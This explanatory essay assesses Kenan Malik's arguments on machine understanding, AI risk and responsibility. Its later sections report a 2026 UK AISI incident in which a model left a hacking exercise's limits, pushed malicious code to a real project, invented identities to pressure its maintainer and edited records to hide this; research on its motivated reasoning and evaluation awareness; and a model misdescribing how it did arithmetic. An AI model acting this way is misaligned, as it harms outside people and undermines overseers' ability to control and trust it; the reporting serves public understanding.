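The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word. His opponents think this assumes what he needs to prove. *Capish, Comprehendes, Computes?*, a recent book chapter on machine comprehension, sides with Searle because "no part of the system possesses comprehension", but the same is true of a Chinese speaker's brain, in which no single cell understands the language.

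Defenders of the robot reply concede that the room lacks understanding, but argue that if the computer were put in a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the camera's signals would only be more symbols to the man in the room. Others have proposed a program that copies the activity of a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Still others point out that we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, and ask why machines should face a stricter test. The philosopher Dennett thought the story worked only through "cute tricks". He complained, in part, that readers picture a man shuffling a few slips of paper, when any program that could hold a conversation would be unimaginably complex.

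Malik cannot simply adopt Searle's position, because he rejects half of it. As Dover noted, the book rejects both Searle, who puts the mind in the brain's hardware, and Dennett, who puts it in the software, because both put it inside the head. That leaves Malik exposed to two of the replies to Searle. *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (National Humanities Center, 2009) treats the systems reply as a case of extended cognition, in which thinking is spread across people and their tools. This is close to Malik's own view of the mind. If the mind is a set of relationships, finding no meaning inside the machine proves little.

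The robot reply is even more awkward for Malik. Searle can say that no silicon machine will ever understand merely by running a program, but on Malik's account the machine lacks a body and a social life, and engineers might one day supply both. Reeves, who agreed with the book, drew this conclusion in 2014, when a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy was said to have passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. He wrote that AI would never truly mimic human consciousness unless such programs could develop "independent social and cultural networks". Malik calls the absence of meaning a fundamental problem for "any form of artificial intelligence", but his reasons support only a claim about the machines built so far.

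### What later models change

Competence, understanding and consciousness are different things, and AI's progress tells us more about some of them than others. Competence is what a system can do. In December 2022, Malik cited ChatGPT answers in which nine women could produce a baby in one month, a kilo of beef weighed more than a kilo of compressed air, and crushed glass was a useful health supplement. Current models answer all three correctly. This hardly refutes Malik, who expected the next version to make fewer errors, and models still invent facts.

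He was wrong, however, about one limit. In the LaMDA column he wrote that social context tripped up the most adept machines, and gave the example of a test question that asks why Jordan, who wanted to tell Tracy a secret, leaned towards Tracy. Language models of the time did much worse than people on such questions, but today's models readily answer that Jordan didn't want anyone else to hear. They learned this without a social life of their own, so answering such questions does not require one.

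A mathematical result from 2026 is a harder test of the word "mimic", which Malik took from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, because there was no human solution to imitate. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that Anthropic had posted a five-page paper on 2 December, signed by its model Claude, that settled this decades-old problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, on a certain type of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space, other than the zero point alone, into itself. The paper shows that the answer is no by giving a counterexample. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

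Malik could answer that a proof checker is a perfect Chinese room. It confirms by rule that each line follows from earlier ones, and nobody thinks it understands operators. That is a fair reply about checking proofs, but finding one is different, because the rules allow endless useless steps and the prover has to choose the few that lead to a proof. Malik's third step also looks weakest in mathematics. Nobody has bodily experience of an infinite-dimensional space, and human mathematicians too learn what their terms mean largely from definitions and from how the concepts relate to one another.

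In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, though the word was not in the prompt, and that led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model also used some of the same internal features for an idea, such as smallness, whether the prompt was in English, French or Chinese. A system that only knew which words tend to go together would not need to work like this. Malik's description of ChatGPT as learning "what words and phrases are associated with others" is accurate about the training but leaves out much of what the training produces.

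One finding from the same research supports his argument. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method children learn at school. This was how a person would explain the sum, not how the model had done it, much as LaMDA had talked about its friends and family.

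Whether this amounts to understanding depends on what the word means. If it means having an internal model of a subject and using it to reach new and correct conclusions, current systems understand some mathematics, and Malik's conclusion is false. He usually means instead that the words matter to the system itself, as they do to someone with a life to lead, and these results are not evidence either way about that. But he also wrote of symbols having an "outside" and an "inside", as if a machine could deal only with the outside, and that has turned out to be wrong. His elm example also weakens his case. A person who can't tell an elm from an ash still refers to elms by relying on botanists, and it is not obvious why a model trained on botanists' books could not do the same.

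The evidence has changed least on consciousness. Malik was right that Lemoine had offered no good reason to think LaMDA sentient, but his argument doesn't show that it wasn't. A program that falsely claims to enjoy family gatherings might in principle still feel something, and a newborn baby feels pain without understanding language. Malik complained in the column that people confuse sentience with self-awareness and intelligence, then argued against sentience almost entirely by discussing meaning. Moving from meaning to sentience is easier for him than for most people, because in 2000 he wrote that animals, "like all machines", lack consciousness, foresight and will. Readers who think that a dog can suffer will want a separate argument about feeling.

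The biologist Richard Dawkins, whose view of humans Malik had attacked in the book, has since concluded that Anthropic's chatbot is conscious. Blix explains in an essay on the case that Dawkins relied on the Turing test. Dawkins could not tell the chatbot's writing from a friend's, and he regarded any new objection to the test as moving the goalposts. Varoufakis (2026), in *AI and the false consciousness trap*, replied that being unable to show that chatbots are not conscious is very different from concluding that they are. This point counts against Dawkins's conclusion, but also against flat denials that a chatbot is sentient, such as Malik's about LaMDA.

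### Knowledge as a commodity

Malik ended the ChatGPT column by suggesting, in the words of the educator John Warner, that if a chatbot could write grade A essays, that was "mainly a comment on what we value". He made this the subject of a longer essay on 3 August 2025, which the Observer printed under the headline *AI thrives where thinking is devalued*.

In the blog version of *Knowledge Is More Than a Commodity*, Malik (2025) starts with a 1940 survey of what working-class children read outside school. Most of them would leave school at 14. Their reading in the previous month included *Jane Eyre*, *Gulliver's Travels* and *The Pickwick Papers*, and the boys had read four to six books each. He also quotes a Nottinghamshire miner who read Chaucer and Darwin underground and once became so absorbed in a poem that he let full coal tubs crash into empty ones. He contrasts these examples with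 an Oxford professor's claim that students who could once read three books a week now struggle to finish one in three weeks.

This is thin evidence of decline, and Malik admits that people dispute such claims and that they carry "a whiff of a moral panic". A miner who went on to write his autobiography was hardly typical. The man who organised the 1940 survey himself worried that boys read too little, and only detective and adventure stories.

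The essay's main argument is about universities, and Learnopoly's *The prosperous AI where education has been devalued*, a reworded copy, outlines it. AI has benefited from a culture that already valued knowledge for its uses, rather than being the main cause of the decline of reading and thought. In 1963 the Robbins report called for more university places in Britain because learning was good in itself. The 2010 Browne report on university funding justified universities by what students would get out of them. A student who has learned to see a degree as a purchase has little reason not to let a chatbot do the thinking. In *Low-Value Degrees or Low-Value People?*, Malik (2024) had already attacked ministers who wanted to cut "low-value" courses, under a headline question about why only the affluent should have their souls enriched at university.

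This fits his view of what makes people human. If understanding comes from taking part in shared argument and inquiry, a student who hands in a chatbot's essay has missed the part of the exercise that matters, however good the essay is. Students would therefore have a reason to keep writing their own essays even if the chatbot understood every word.

Malik's argument, though, gives AI too little weight as an explanation of why students cheat. For 133 years, Princeton let students sit exams unsupervised if they signed a promise not to cheat. Hendrick reports in *The Death of the University Degree* that the faculty voted in May 2026 to end the practice. It had survived decades when, by Malik's account, universities were already turning knowledge into a commodity, but it ended within four years of ChatGPT's release.

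## Why does he say that fear of AI is the wrong worry?

Malik's case against alarm about AI rests on a political argument as well as his claim that chatbots understand nothing. He thinks that talk of existential risk, meaning the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, distracts the public from people who already do harm with the technology. He made the political argument first, in February 2018, four months before his column on Project Debater.

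### Old problems in sharper forms

That month 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and campaign groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, about threats from technology that already existed or would within five years. In one of their scenarios, a robot carrying a hidden bomb joins the cleaning robots at Germany's finance ministry, recognises the minister's face and detonates the bomb. In *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*, Malik (2018) took these researchers more seriously than he took Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk, whose warnings about the end of humanity he compared to belief in the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. But he thought they had found only "sharper forms of the problems with which we are already grappling". He argued that a person could also carry explosives up to a minister, so the fault lies with the ministry's security.

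Malik also worried about the remedies. Frightened people might accept more state surveillance for the sake of safe AI, and the researchers had suggested sharing some findings only with selected people and institutions. He asked whether such measures might lead to a dystopia of their own.

He was less perceptive about deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body. He noted that people mostly used them to put celebrities into pornography, before discussing fake political videos and arguing that thirty years of Photoshop had taught the public to be sceptical. Sexual deepfakes have since harmed many women and girls who are not famous, and in 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish them without consent. This supports his general view that the harm would come from people misusing available software. But scepticism doesn't protect the victims, who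 can be humiliated even when everybody knows the video is fake.

A reader commenting on the blog version wrote that nobody really understood how many-layered neural networks operated, and that these networks might develop "undetected pathologies that would wreak havoc when triggered". Malik had described AI as clever software that does good or harm depending on who uses it. That description leaves out faults that neither the makers nor the users know about.

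In October 2019, Malik (2019) wrote about fear of technology in general in *Our fears will be realised if we become afraid of technology*. He recalled the Arab uprisings of 2011, when commentators credited Twitter and Facebook with bringing revolution. By 2019, many of them blamed the same companies for undermining democracy. Malik thought both views treated technology as if it acted by itself. In his view, people who feared it were giving up control over the tools they used by demanding that social media companies police the internet harder. His example doesn't quite fit, because Apple had just withdrawn an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police under pressure from the Chinese government, not because its users were afraid.

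### The arrest of Randal Quran Reid

On the day after Thanksgiving in 2022, Randal Quran Reid was driving to his mother's home in Georgia when police stopped and arrested him for thefts in Louisiana, a state he says he had never visited (Fortune, 2023). He spent six days in jail. In *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, Malik (2023) thought this case should be at the centre of the debate about AI.

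Thieves had taken expensive handbags from a shop in Metairie, outside New Orleans. A detective in Jefferson Parish ran an image from the shop's security camera through Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, which wrongly matched it to Reid. In a sworn statement, the detective said only that "a credible source" had identified Reid. Nobody checked where Reid had been that day, and his phone records later placed him in Georgia. A second detective, in Baton Rouge, then used the same identification to get another warrant.

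Malik points out that people built and trained the software, and other people chose to deploy it. Officers accepted the match without question, obtained a warrant by calling it a credible source, and would not reconsider when Reid protested. Blaming AI for the arrest is an example of what the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury calls "moral outsourcing", or blaming machines for human decisions. Malik sees the same habit in warnings that AI will destroy jobs, since employers and governments decide whether to cut them. He also sees it in headlines about "racist and sexist algorithms", which leave out the people who write and use them.

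Later evidence mostly strengthens Malik's reading. Reid sued, and on 13 May 2025 he accepted $200,000 from the sheriff's office, which admitted no fault. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* adds that the office had obtained warrants against two other people for the same theft and later withdrew them. One judge had signed all the warrants on the word of "a credible source". In January 2023, after Reid's release, a deputy chief reminded commanders that a match was only a lead and that an arrest needed other evidence. Detroit settled a similar case with Robert Williams. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reported that the city would pay him $300,000 and change how its police use the technology. In both places, better police rules would have prevented the arrest even with the same software.

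The software still matters, because facial recognition makes more false matches for people of colour. Even careful officers who rely on it will investigate more innocent Black people. Malik mentions this bias but counts it as a human decision because people made the software. By that standard, every software fault is a human decision, so no example could count against his argument.

### Whose values, and whose secrets?

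In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Malik (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation*, compared the episode to *Fawlty Towers* but thought it exposed a real contradiction. OpenAI began as a non-profit that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, which raised more than $11 billion from Microsoft. Malik wrote that dread of AI "seems to have driven" the attempt to remove Altman. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, which fits Malik's concern about secrecy better than his concern about dread of AI.

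He also attacked alignment, the effort to make AI follow human values and intentions, in the column. People disagree about values, he pointed out, so somebody has to choose which ones the machine will follow. Britain's new Online Safety Act, for example, pleased people who prioritized protection from online harm but alarmed those who prioritized free speech and privacy. He added that algorithmic bias, or systematic unfairness in a program's results, shows that AI is already aligned with human values, because the bias comes from data about a society that discriminates.

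The question of who chooses is a good one, and alignment researchers have no agreed answer to it. Malik's point about bias is weaker. If an employer wants a fair recruitment program and gets a biased one, the program does not do what its owner intended, which is a failure of alignment in the ordinary sense. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including within the limits it has been given. The problem of making a model do what its owner intends would remain even if everyone agreed about values.

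*Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (Malik, March 2024), his fullest account of the politics, begins with H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. Wells imagined atomic bombs small enough to carry in a handbag, a war that destroys the old order, and a world government that imposes peace without asking anyone's permission. "The governed will show their consent by silence," says Egbert, the king of England. Malik connects this to the politics of the time, when many educated people, including the socialist Beatrice Webb, doubted that working-class voters could be trusted with the country. He uses the term "Egbert manoeuvre" for the claim that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, beyond the reach of democratic pressure.

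His main evidence is a set of emails that OpenAI had published days earlier, in reply to a lawsuit from Musk, one of its founders, who accused it of putting profit before humanity. In one, written years before, Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered, "Yup." When OpenAI later kept the workings of its models secret, Sutskever defended this as a way to stop malicious people from causing great harm. Malik concluded that fear had become a way to avoid scrutiny, and that Musk was no keener on openness than OpenAI.

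He returned to the subject when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and technology shares fell. *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (Malik, 2025) appeared in the Observer under a headline crediting the company with ripping away "AI's veil of mystique".

The emails show that OpenAI's founders planned secrecy early and agreed about it, but not that the danger was a pretext. People who sincerely feared misuse would also have withheld the science. Calls for restriction don't always bypass democracy, either. Elected governments license nuclear power stations and can license AI too. In the Reid column, Malik himself wanted regulation through which people could "collectively shape our relationship to AI". His objection is therefore strongest against companies that cite the danger of their products and then ask to regulate themselves.

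### Who gives the warnings

In the Reid column Malik also discussed a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Malik wondered why people who believed this kept spending billions on the technology, and suggested that presenting a product as immensely powerful flatters its makers and helps their profits.

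The explanation doesn't cover all the signatories. Alongside Altman, Malik names Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI. Bengio is a university professor who does not run an AI company, and Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the risks. Hinton has continued to warn about them, and an essay in the New Statesman (2026) gives his estimate as a 10 to 20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades.

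Malik's own columns also make it harder to believe that the executives are pretending. In November 2023 he quoted Altman describing his stock of guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and he treated fear of the apocalypse as a genuine part of Silicon Valley's culture. Someone who sincerely fears the technology might still build it if they decided that rivals would build it anyway and that someone careful should get there first. Anthropic's founders reason this way. The argument is convenient for them and may be wrong, but it answers Malik's question without assuming that anyone is lying.

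A warning can be true even if the people giving it have a commercial motive. A drug company that exaggerates a disease to sell its cure may still be right that the disease is dangerous. A commercial motive is a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell, and by 2026 there was a good deal of such evidence.

### How far off?

Malik wrote in June 2023 that AGI remained a long way off. That November he quoted Grady Booch, a chief scientist at IBM, who thought it would not arrive even in the lifetime of "your children's children". In March 2024 Malik wrote that superintelligent machines were also a long way off, and that existing models were "not about to extinguish humanity". His last known column on AI is the August 2025 essay on knowledge, the newest post under the AI tag on his blog, so he has no known response to the results of 2026.

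Those results are hard to reconcile with a distance of several generations. Besides the solution of the invariant subspace problem in December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. He also reports that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, calls the model "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", meaning it is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its score on a broad index of AI capabilities at 174, a record and above the earlier trend.

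Their organisation, the research group Epoch AI, has also produced the best recent evidence for Malik's view. It gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would a colleague's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard for an employee on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that ordinary benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is because they favour tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train their models for the test.

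Malik was right that no machine of early 2024 was close to doing everything a person can, and none does so yet. But today's models can already do much of the work. In the October round of Epoch's tests, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. AI had failed all of Epoch's Anson Ho's own tasks in February 2026, but he expected it to do better by the end of the decade. Malik's main reason for confidence was that chatbots merely predict the next word. That reason no longer holds, since systems trained to predict words now prove theorems that mathematicians could not. "A long way" was a defensible guess in 2024, but anyone repeating it now would need a better argument.

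### A model that attacked a stranger

In the November 2023 column, Malik dismissed the idea that machines might one day exercise power over people as "speculation unwarranted by current developments". He wrote that tools rarely cause harm by themselves. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, is a direct test of that claim.

In July 2026 UK AISI gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. Anthropic's Mythos 5 looked for a way in on the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a public software project run by people unconnected to the test, then invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code,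 and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs of the exercise, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Malik could again point to human decisions. AISI's staff connected the models to the internet on purpose and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Nobody had told the models not to deceive people, and nobody was watching them live. AISI admits all of this, but it also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, and that nobody ever instructed it to deceive.

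AISI then replayed the incident in a simulation to find out what would make the model stop. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published that October, describes how the researchers edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 carried on in every run. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 runs out of 25. Yet when asked separately, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person. In its reasoning, it tended to conclude on poor grounds that the maintainer was part of the simulation. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use.

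The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", because the errors always favoured carrying on with the task. Several other models also attacked outsiders in simulated tests, though less often. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never did, but they were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers cannot tell how much the models' behaviour has improved. All these experiments concern hacking exercises, which may be weak evidence of how the models behave elsewhere.

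Malik's view of responsibility still holds. AISI's staff chose the conditions and Anthropic trained the model, so it would be moral outsourcing for either to blame the software. But establishing who is responsible doesn't explain what happened or how to prevent it. In Reid's case, people took every harmful step, and the detective who ran the facial recognition search could have checked the result before seeking a warrant. At AISI, no person chose the target or the lies. Malik wrote in the Reid column that "there is no machine without a human," which is true, but AISI's staff didn't know what the model was doing until a security alarm went off.

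AISI's staff made human errors, as Malik would expect, but they made them by trusting the machine too much rather than fearing it too much. AISI says it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable. It had not forbidden deception because that hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.

The investigation does support him about secrecy. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's training rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that the model learned to believe whatever let it continue. They could not test this properly because they lacked details of the training. AISI, a government institute with privileged access to the model, still depends on Anthropic for the facts it would need to explain an attack on a member of the public.

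### Do the two worries compete?

Malik's case also depends on the claim that an "obsession with fantasy fears" hides problems such as false arrests. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, people cared more about present harms than about catastrophe. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

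Writers who take existential risk seriously welcomed the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concedes that one concern sometimes crowds out another, but argues that people should generally assume claims of crowding out are false. AISI's planned remedies suggest why the concerns can go together, since closer monitoring and tighter limits on what a model can reach would also help against people who misuse AI deliberately.

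The experiments measured what individuals thought soon after reading a few headlines. A long debate about extinction might still take newspaper space and ministers' time away from a wrongful arrest, but the experiments did not measure this. In the column about Altman, Malik made the sharper accusation that powerful people find it useful to describe problems as technological and as lying in the future. A survey of the public cannot settle that claim, because it concerns companies and governments.
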